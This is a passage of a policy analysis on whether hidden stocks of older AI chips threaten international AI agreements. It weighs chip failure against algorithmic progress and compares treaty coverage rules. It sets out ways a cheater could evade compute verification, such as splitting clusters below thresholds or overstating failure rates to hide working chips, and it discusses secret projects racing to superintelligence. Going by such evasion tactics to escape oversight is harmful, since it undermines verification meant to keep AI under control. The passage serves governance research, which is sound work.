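Pilz and colleagues describe what happens when a technology reaches a natural performance ceiling, as software practically had by the early 2000s in recognizing handwritten digits. The leaders stop improving, better methods keep making their level cheaper to reach, and the others catch up. A legal limit has the same effect, except that it binds only those who obey it, so someone with hidden chips can catch up and then go past the limit.

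The owner of 10,000 hidden A100s could complete a training run of 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. That is 39 times the largest new run allowed under the strictest proposal, so with equally good methods the owner would be ahead of every law-abiding developer from the start. Models trained before the agreement would still be better, because the largest known runs of late 2025 used 13 times as much computation. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 3 each year, the owner could close that gap in 2.3 years. At a factor of 10, it would take just over a year.

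The parties to a halt would keep one advantage because they could run existing models on the world's declared chips, which have more than 10,000 times the computing power of the hidden stock. Pilz and colleagues expect leaders near a ceiling could still defend themselves by running more copies of their models. Thousands of copies can search software for flaws, but they may be of little use against a new pathogen or a model smarter than all of them.

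Aarne and Petrie propose limits that countries would renegotiate as technology changes, rather than a permanent freeze. Leading developers could continue within agreed rules, so a fixed stock of old chips would become less of a threat to them each year, though Aarne and Petrie still want a census of existing chips. This conclusion doesn't apply to an agreement that stops the leaders. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that in an extended pause, more and more people become able to build the models that the leaders have put on hold, and that stopping them might take global coordination and strict oversight of computing power.

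### Failure and progress combined

Chip failures shrink a hidden stock, and algorithmic progress makes the surviving chips more useful. If a share *f* of the chips fails each year and the requirement falls by a factor *a*, the usable stock changes each year by

(1 − *f*) × *a*.

The stock loses usefulness only if *a* is below 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). If 1% of chips fail each year, progress would have to be slower than 1% a year. If 9% fail, it would have to be slower than 10%, and at the 20% failure rate of Titan's old cards in their last years, slower than 25%. Every overall estimate of past progress is far above these thresholds. Gundlach and colleagues' lowest figure, for tiny training runs, is about a 20-fold gain over ten years, or 35% a year, which would still more than offset failures at Titan's rate.

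The next table applies the formula to 10,000 A100s. The last column gives the number of A100s that would be equally useful with today's methods. The failure rates assume that owners can get repairs and spare parts while production continues but not after it halts.

| Scenario | Failures per year (*f*) | Efficiency factor (*a*) | Yearly change | Worth after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race continues | 1% | 10 | × 9.9 | 9.7 million A100s |
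| Production halted, research open | 9% | 3 | × 2.73 | 203,000 A100s |
| Both halted, some secret research | 9% | 1.2 | × 1.09 | 13,000 A100s |
| Both halted | 9% | 1 | × 0.91 | 7,500 A100s |

These figures describe capability rather than legal limits. Three years from now, a run of 10^25 FLOP will produce a better model than it would today. If an agreement never lowered its threshold, the hidden stock would slowly get weaker relative to that threshold, even as the models it could train improved.

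**If the race continues**, the hidden stock falls far behind. The training budgets of notable models have grown about fourfold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Three more years of this growth would widen the gap between the hidden stock and the largest runs from a factor of 13 to about 900. Even with an efficiency factor of only 3, the stock's owner could still beat the best models of late 2025 within those three years. Whether that matters depends on how well everyone else has prepared. The owner may learn the newest methods late, because leading companies publish much less than they used to.

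**If production stops but research stays open**, the value of *a* is very uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues give reasons to expect slower progress, but Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that progress could speed up. Once AI can do AI research, better AI would improve the research, which would produce better AI, possibly leading to dramatic advances within months on a fixed supply of chips. Two obstacles are that the chips can run only a limited number of experiments and that each new model takes months to train, but Forethought thinks there are plausible ways around both.

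Ho used to think such an explosion was more likely, and now expects a shortage of computing power to be a serious but not necessarily decisive obstacle. In October 2026 Epoch AI's answer to whether AI could automate AI research was "not yet". The 3 in the table is therefore a moderate guess. Open research would still help anyone with hidden chips, who could download each improvement without employing any researchers.

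**If both stop**, ageing does help the agreement, but slowly. At 9% a year, the stock loses half its usefulness in seven years. A little cheating would be enough to undo this, since a secret research team that improved efficiency by 20% a year would more than make up for the failures. Scher and colleagues think a research ban is enforceable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They also want monitored training runs to use only approved methods, so that an unfamiliar technique would reveal forbidden research.

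Progress also affects how long a training run should last. If methods cannot be changed during a run, an owner who starts today must use today's methods until it ends. An owner who wants the best possible model by a certain date should therefore wait, then train for the last 1 ÷ ln *a* years before it. That is about 11 months when *a* is 3 and five months when it is 10. An owner with that aim would not spend 13 years matching a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 10,000 A100s. When *a* is 3, the longest sensible run on those chips would be about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is still above the limits in two of the four proposed bans. A run of several years makes sense only if research has stopped, so an agreement that succeeded in stopping research would have to watch for small clusters that run continuously for years.

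### Running and adapting existing models

Limits on training do not stop old chips from running models that have already been trained. If one of those models is dangerous, an agreement has to control its use as well. Scher and colleagues accept that this would be more invasive, and see that as a reason to stop before such a model exists.

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up 500 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold the model and have 140 gigabytes left for processing tasks. A stock of 10,000 A100s could run 1,250 copies of the model, and each copy could handle many tasks at once.

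The cost would rarely deter an attacker. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working attacks on software for about $24 each, enough to rent one A100 for 18 hours in December 2025. Running models is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Part of that fall comes from newer hardware and competition between companies, which don't help an owner who has only old chips. An earlier study of prices tried to remove both effects and found that efficiency alone improved about threefold a year. At that rate, an old server could do three times as much useful work each year as the year before, until it broke.

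An owner can also adapt a model someone else has trained. The strictest proposal limits such post-training to 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of what it allows for a full training run. Ten thousand A100s can do that much computation in 22 hours, and 1,000 can do it in nine days. Epoch AI lists estimates that a single good post-training technique often improves a model as much as multiplying its training computation by 5 to 30.

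In this case, controlling the models offers more protection than controlling the chips. Aarne and Petrie expect that people with a few untracked chips would pose little threat because they could not get the most powerful models. That holds only while developers keep those models secret and secure. Pilz and colleagues stress that publishing a model's parameters is irreversible, and Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to break into only one protected device to extract a model. After that, a few dozen old chips would be enough to use it.

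### Memory, networks and number formats

Everything so far treats an A100 as a slower version of a new chip. For some work it is worse than that.

An owner of A100s has to use 16-bit numbers, which takes more time and electricity than using the shorter formats of newer chips. The resulting model is no worse, since longer numbers are more precise. But when researchers design new methods around the shorter formats, an owner of A100s would gain less from those methods than the efficiency factors above imply.

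Small stocks of chips don't have enough memory to train large models. A common way of training needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips have to store several numbers for each one. Sixteen H100s have a total of 1,280 gigabytes, enough for at most 80 billion parameters before counting the memory for intermediate results. This makes the 16-chip allowance safer than the chips' speed alone suggests. Memory hardly constrains a stock of 10,000 A100s, which together have at least 400,000 gigabytes.

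The most likely weak point of a large hidden stock is its network. Training at 40% of rated speed requires fast connections between all the servers, which are expensive, specialised and difficult to set up. A stock assembled from smuggled servers may lack them. Splitting the chips among ten buildings to avoid detection slows training further, because chips that are far apart spend more time waiting for data from each other. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 A100s takes three months at 40% of rated speed, six months at 20% and a year at 10%.

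Experts disagree about how long this obstacle will last. Aarne and Petrie think it unlikely that anyone will ever train a leading model across many home computers, while Koopmanschap and Barten expect methods that need less communication to make small, scattered sites more useful. Both could be right, because training across a few medium-sized sites with good connections is much easier than training across thousands of homes. In the meantime, an owner with poor connections can still run existing models.

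## How proposed agreements treat older chips

Most proposals for international AI agreements would cover old chips as well as new ones. A few leave old chips out, mainly because many of these chips lack the security features needed for monitoring. Hardly any proposals rely on old chips becoming harmless as they age.

### Designs for chips with built-in security

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out one of the first detailed ways to check whether a country or company had trained a forbidden model. It has three steps:

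1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a copy of the part of the AI model in the chip's memory.
2. The chip's owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. Inspectors examine a random sample of chips and check that every saved copy came from a run in the owner's records.

Sampling works well if the inspectors have a complete list of chips. If a secret run used a tenth of an owner's chips, a sample of 44 would include at least one of those chips 99% of the time. But inspectors can't sample a chip that isn't on the list, so Shavit also wants governments to track each new chip through the supply chain.

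By 2023, companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Shavit concedes that many of these lacked the necessary security features, and that governments might not be able to add them or even find the chips. The paper then comes close to arguing that old chips can be ignored: "These older chips' importance may gradually decrease with Moore's Law." Moore's law is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. It describes improvement in new chips, so the paper suggests that better chips may dilute the old stock, not that old chips will fail.

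Shavit doesn't rely on it heavily. He adds that unmonitored chips set a minimum size for the training runs that inspectors can reliably detect. The 10,000 A100s in the earlier examples would put that minimum at 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP for a one-year run. An owner who somehow gathered 200,000 A100s would raise it to 7.9 × 10^26 FLOP, above the largest known runs of late 2025. Better new chips don't lower this minimum. Shavit hopes that the most capable models will need more computing power than the unmonitored chips can supply, which depends on the largest training runs continuing to grow.

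Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) also concentrates on mechanisms built into cutting-edge chips. The history it recounts gives some support to starting with new chips and adding old ones later. Nuclear inspections covered only research reactors at first and eventually every nuclear facility in a country. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones. Baker therefore recommends building an incomplete system early, with enough legal authority to close its gaps quickly when governments want to.

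International nuclear inspectors concentrated on the sites that countries had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Governments strengthened the system only after Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections. Chips are also harder than reactors to add to an agreement later, because they can change hands several times while negotiators decide whether to count them.

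Koopmanschap and Barten leave older chips without built-in security out of scope. How many chips this excludes depends on what counts as built-in security. A natural dividing line is the H100, Nvidia's first GPU with "confidential computing", which encrypts data in use and lets others verify the chip's state. Everything up to the A100 would then be out of scope. Epoch AI's two estimates imply that Nvidia has made between 1.7 and 2.6 million chips of the A100's generation, equivalent to roughly 540,000 to 830,000 H100s. That is enough for at least 170 stocks of the size in the earlier examples. Most of these chips are probably in ordinary data centres, but Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis can't confirm this because it excludes them.

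### Drafts that cover old clusters

A draft treaty can avoid the question of chip age by setting its threshold by computing power. The draft on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book arguing that superintelligence would lead to human extinction, would require any group of connected AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in monitored facilities. MIRI's proposed agreement uses the same threshold.

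The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents equals 50 A100s or six B200s. An A100's rating is based on its speed with 8-bit whole numbers, which developers rarely use for training. At half their rated speed, 50 A100s using 16-bit arithmetic would take four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 16 H100s using 8-bit numbers would take two. The threshold is therefore stricter on older chips than on newer ones when they are used for training.

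The notes to the draft give several reasons for setting the threshold at 16. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few hobbyists would own one by accident. A lower threshold would also be harder to enforce, because smaller clusters are harder to find. The treaty's inspectorate could still lower the threshold later, for example to eight.

To find existing chips, governments could go through distributors' sales records, interview technicians who build data centres and require owners to report their chips. Scher and colleagues add electricity monitoring, challenge inspections (visits to a suspected site at another party's request) and protection for whistleblowers. These methods work for old hardware because none of them depends on a security feature in the chip, although sales records get less useful each time a chip is resold.

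Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. This could be expensive for old chips, and some owners of a few dozen A100s might prefer to scrap them. Paying these owners to destroy their chips under supervision could cost less than housing the chips for years.

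The draft's main gap is chips outside any cluster. Governments need only make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to notice when somebody assembles a new cluster. The drafters considered requiring registration of every chip outside a cluster but decided against it, partly because they expect few of these chips to be unaccounted for once all the clusters are on record. That may be true of honest owners, but someone with 10,000 H100s could keep them in 625 separate groups of 16, each too small to count as a cluster, and connect them later.

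The notes also discuss phasing in declarations by cluster size. Owners of more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would have ten days to declare them, owners of more than 10,000 would have another 30 days, and so on for smaller clusters. This would keep the workload within what inspectors can handle, but it would also give owners of small clusters more time to hide them.

### Taking a census before the records go stale

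Aarne and Petrie would begin with a census of existing chips and set a low threshold for registration. On a fixed date, every owner would report the model, serial number and location of each chip, and inspectors would check these reports against the chip makers' shipping records. Suppose makers had shipped 100,000 A100s to a country. If owners there registered 85,000 and could prove that they had scrapped or exported another 6,000, inspectors would know that 9,000 were missing.

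Accounting for chips gets harder as they age, because an owner can hide working chips by claiming they have failed. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and 1% fail each year, but the owner tells inspectors that 9% do, citing the well-known figure based on Meta's training log. After five years, about 95,000 chips still work, but the owner declares only 62,000 and can secretly use the other 33,000. Inspectors can prevent this by asking to see every failed chip, but only if they know which chips the owner had to begin with.

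Once the chips are on a list, inspectors have to confirm that they haven't been moved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes two ways to do this. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras, or a mechanism on each chip could prove its location remotely. Governments could start physical inspections immediately, so they are the obvious method for old chips. The remote method would save a lot of travel, but it needs hardware that owners can't easily tamper with.

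It might be possible to add such hardware to old chips. The notes to the If Anyone Builds It draft suggest that developing mechanisms secure enough for rival states could take another two to five years. Installing them on existing chips might then take one to two years, provided governments already know where the chips are. Shavit was less optimistic in 2023. If the notes are right, exempting old chips now would also rule out retrofitting them later.

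### Plan A and the missing 1.5%

*AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a group of AI forecasters called the AI Futures Project, has the most specific target for tracking existing chips. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence. Under this recommended course, which *AI 2040* calls Plan A, chip production continues and both countries monitor the data centres where the chips go.

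Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by a contributor to the scenario, says the forecasters expect to track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and investigators would trace the rest through the customer records of companies like Nvidia and TSMC. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of the plan gives a figure of about 99%, but this is the share of AI computing power in large data centres that countries could declare.

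Both figures are much better than today's. Chips with no identifiable owner made up about 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and smuggled chips alone made up about 3%. If the total grew 2.5-fold a year for three years, dilution would cut the untraced share from 5% to 1.5% without any search, as long as no more than about 1.3% of new computing power went missing. The recent leakage rate seems to have been more than twice that, so Plan A needs either tighter control of new chips before the deal or a successful search afterwards.

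A small percentage can also amount to a large number of missing chips. After three years of such growth, the world would have about 312 million H100-equivalents, and 1.5% of them would be 4.7 million, nearly a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In theory, they could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about three days. No one could hide that many chips in one place, but a small fraction of them would be enough for the runs that stricter proposals would ban.

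Plan A accepts that some chips will stay hidden. According to Astral Codex Ten, it assumes that China hides the missing 1.5% and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. By Plan A's calculations, also as reported by Astral Codex Ten, this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that could give China a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox similarly report that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with monitored projects.

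Plan A's claim is about relative relevance. It is partly justified because the monitored projects keep advancing, but it holds only for a limited time. Astral Codex Ten warns that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, neither side can be sure that the other isn't cheating. The scenario's answer is to achieve the deal's purpose within a decade or two, before hidden chips become dangerous enough to upset the deal.

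How long that takes depends on how fast training methods improve. Plan A would make AI research public, so a secret project could use it too. The plan would also have regulators slow the improvement of methods and let AI advance mainly through more computing power. One critic in an online discussion of the plan doubts that regulators could slow that improvement by more than half. If methods would otherwise make training ten times as efficient each year, half the pace would still make it about 3.2 times as efficient each year.

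### The same hidden chips under a halt

In that discussion, the critic asked why governments with the will to carry out Plan A wouldn't dismantle the chip supply chain instead. An AI Futures Project author answered that this might work as well or better, but would make hidden chips more important. The author argued that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little strategic advantage under Plan A. But if everyone else had given up advanced chips, the same project could make training ten or a hundred times as efficient over a decade or so, and then be only a few years from automating AI research.

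The critic replied with the first premise of the case for ignoring old chips: "GPUs probably mostly break after about 5 years of use." If that means half fail within five years, the annual failure rate would be 13%, which is 16 to 36 times the replacement rates on Delta, the Illinois supercomputer. The critic's other replies are better, and give good reasons to think that a secret project might fail under a halt. The critic argues that spies would probably discover the project (over 70% likely, in the critic's estimate), that countries that had destroyed their own chip factories would be ready to bomb it, and that even an owner who built a very capable AI would have few other chips and robots to put it in charge of. These reasons depend on detection and deterrence, which have little to do with the age of the chips.

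Plan A has a similar weakness if the deal breaks down. It calls for each side to be able to destroy the other's computing power, so that neither gains by abandoning the deal, but hidden chips would escape destruction. If 1.5% of the world's computing power was hidden and the two sides destroyed 90% of the rest, the hidden share would rise to 13% of what remained.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises a different objection. The more chips and good software the monitored companies accumulate, the faster and more dangerous an AI race would be if the deal collapsed. Forethought, which studies how societies might handle very capable AI, thinks a single project that cheated at that point might reach superintelligence within a week. This is a serious drawback of relying on dilution, because the new production that makes hidden chips look insignificant also makes a collapse more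 dangerous.

### Three coverage rules and one untraced stock

To compare coverage rules, suppose that an agreement begins with a million H100-equivalents untraced:

- 160,000 B200s, worth 400,000 H100-equivalents
- 500,000 H100s
- 312,500 A100s, worth 100,000 H100-equivalents

Nobody knows the real mix of older and newer chips. The 60% of computing power assumed here to come from older chips is somewhat higher than the share in Epoch AI's figures for smuggled chips, to allow for old hardware that businesses bought legally and never disclosed.

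The table applies three rules to this stock. The first covers only Blackwell and later chips, along with equally recent chips from other makers. The second covers every chip at least as fast as an A100. The third covers the same chips as the second but sets lighter requirements for the older ones.

| | Recent chips only | Performance line | Tiers by age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt chips in the stock | 812,500 | 0 | 0 |
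| Exempt computing power (H100-equivalents) | 600,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Left untraced if owners declare half of what the rule covers | 800,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Chips to register worldwide, late 2025 | About 5 million | Up to 19.5 million | Up to 19.5 million |
| Work for the first count | 180 inspector-years | Up to 720 inspector-years | Up to 720 inspector-years |

The last row assumes that one inspector takes half an hour to check an eight-chip server and works 1,700 hours a year. It leaves out travel, offices and disputes with owners. Even if the count took ten times as much labor, a few thousand inspectors could finish it in a couple of years. Governments that care enough to limit AI at all could therefore afford to count old chips. Searching for undeclared chips and monitoring what declared chips do would each cost more.

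A coverage rule determines what happens after somebody finds a hidden chip, though it can't find one by itself. If inspectors came across 10,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse, the discovery would prove a violation under the second and third rules. Under the first, keeping the chips undeclared would not be a violation, so inspectors would have to show that they had been used in a banned training run.

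The share of owners who declare their chips also depends on how governments treat those who do. Someone who bought smuggled H100s has a strong reason not to register them if registration leads to prosecution. An amnesty for chips declared by a certain date would probably lead more owners to come forward but also reward some smugglers.

A rule that covers **recent chips only** needs the fewest registrations but misses the most. The exempt H100s in the example could be divided into 50 stocks of 10,000, each able to finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 15 days. The exempt A100s would make another 31 stocks, each taking three months.

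What a rule exempts also depends on when it takes effect. In December 2025, a rule that covered only the newest generation of chips onward would have exempted the seven most powerful publicly known AI clusters, which all still used mainly Hopper chips, according to IFP.

"Recent" can mean made after a fixed date or made within the last few years, and the second definition is much worse. Under a fixed date, a registered chip stays registered. If the definition instead used a moving window of four years, H100s bought in autumn 2024 would leave the register in autumn 2028, about a year before they are fully depreciated on Amazon's shorter schedule. Inspectors would stop tracking these chips shortly before their first owners were likely to sell them. Over a few years, all the Hopper chips Nvidia had sold by late 2025, about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, would leave the register.

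If an agreement covers every chip above a performance line, a line at the A100's speed includes the whole stock in the example, but a buyer can choose chips below it. Nvidia's export-limited H20 is about half as fast as an A100, but it has a lot of fast memory, which makes it good at running existing models. The V100 is also below the line, but 25,000 V100s match 10,000 A100s in 16-bit arithmetic.

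Lowering the threshold to catch these chips would also cover other hardware. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political difficulties with detailed rules for mobile AI devices in sensitive fields like weapons. Even if the threshold stays the same, gaming cards could reach it. If they improve by 36% a year, the rate that Epoch AI found for the 16-bit speed of AI chips, they would go from half the speed of an A100 to above the threshold in a little over two years. Negotiators would then have to register gamers or raise the threshold, and raising it would exempt the A100s.

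A rule could avoid this by considering more than speed. Shavit separates AI chips from gaming cards by how fast they can exchange data with other chips, which matters for large training runs and hardly at all for games. Price is a worse test. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* says Plan A wouldn't affect readers' phones and laptops, because an H100 costs $40,000 and a cheaper device can't contain one. This is reasonable for new consumer electronics, but an A100 cost much less than $40,000 even when new, and used chips will get cheaper as companies replace them.

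The third rule, which would set duties by a chip's age, could require owners of recent chips to accept continuous monitoring, while owners of older ones would register them, report sales and show inspectors the chips that had failed. The heavier duties might resemble those in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, where Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log all their computing by task and type of chip. Their sample entries include H100s alongside newer models. With extra safeguards, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, that is still 60,000 H100-equivalents. Light duties for old chips would add to the uncertainty that already exists about declared chips.

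This rule is risky because owners can use registered chips to break the agreement without moving them. An inspector who visits 10,000 A100s once a year can confirm that they are all in place, but not what they were used for between visits. Light duties are safe only for clusters too small to complete a banned run in a reasonable time. If that time is a year, the cluster must have fewer than 2,500 A100s under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, or fewer than 250 under a limit of 10^24. Larger clusters need full monitoring, however old their chips are.

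These cut-offs would have to fall as training methods improved. A cut-off of 2,500 A100s would fall to about 280 after two years if the computation needed dropped threefold each year, and to 25 if it dropped tenfold. An agreement would need a way to make such changes quickly. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for explaining at length how governments would make computing visible without giving any procedures for making decisions. The same gap would be a problem for any coverage rule that needs yearly updates.

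Tiers with a cap on cluster size are the best of the three options. They keep every old chip on record, which costs little, and reserve expensive monitoring for clusters that could be used for something forbidden. With such a cap, a chip's age matters very little. Age could still determine how chips are monitored, since new chips may be able to report on themselves and old ones will need cameras and visits.

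### When a rule for recent chips would be enough

Exempting old chips would be sound if the limit on training were so high that nobody could secretly gather enough of them to reach it. Reaching the highest limit in the proposals, 10^27 FLOP, would take 40,000 H100s a year. These would draw about 51 megawatts before cooling, which inspectors should be able to detect. But if the limit is meant to prevent a certain capability, and methods become three times as efficient each year, the number of H100s needed for that capability would fall to 10,000 in about 15 months. Detection becomes doubtful at around that number. If methods became ten times as efficient each year, it would take about seven months. A rule covering only recent chips could therefore work for a short agreement with a limit this high, or for a longer one that also stopped research into better methods.

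Exempting older chips could also work if the leaders kept advancing and used their lead to protect everyone else, which is close to Plan A's assumption. Chip production would have to continue, few of the new chips could leak, and the dangers would have to be ones that a more advanced AI can defend against. The deal would also have to last, because the exempt chips would still exist if it broke down.

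An agreement could also safely stop counting older chips if they failed very quickly, but they would have to fail far sooner than the records suggest. It would be more dependable to make owners hand over every chip they retire to be crushed under supervision. Enforcing that would need a list of the old chips and their owners.

The rule fits worst with an agreement that halts production. No new chips would enter the register, and with a four-year window, all the existing ones would drop off it within four years, though most would still work.
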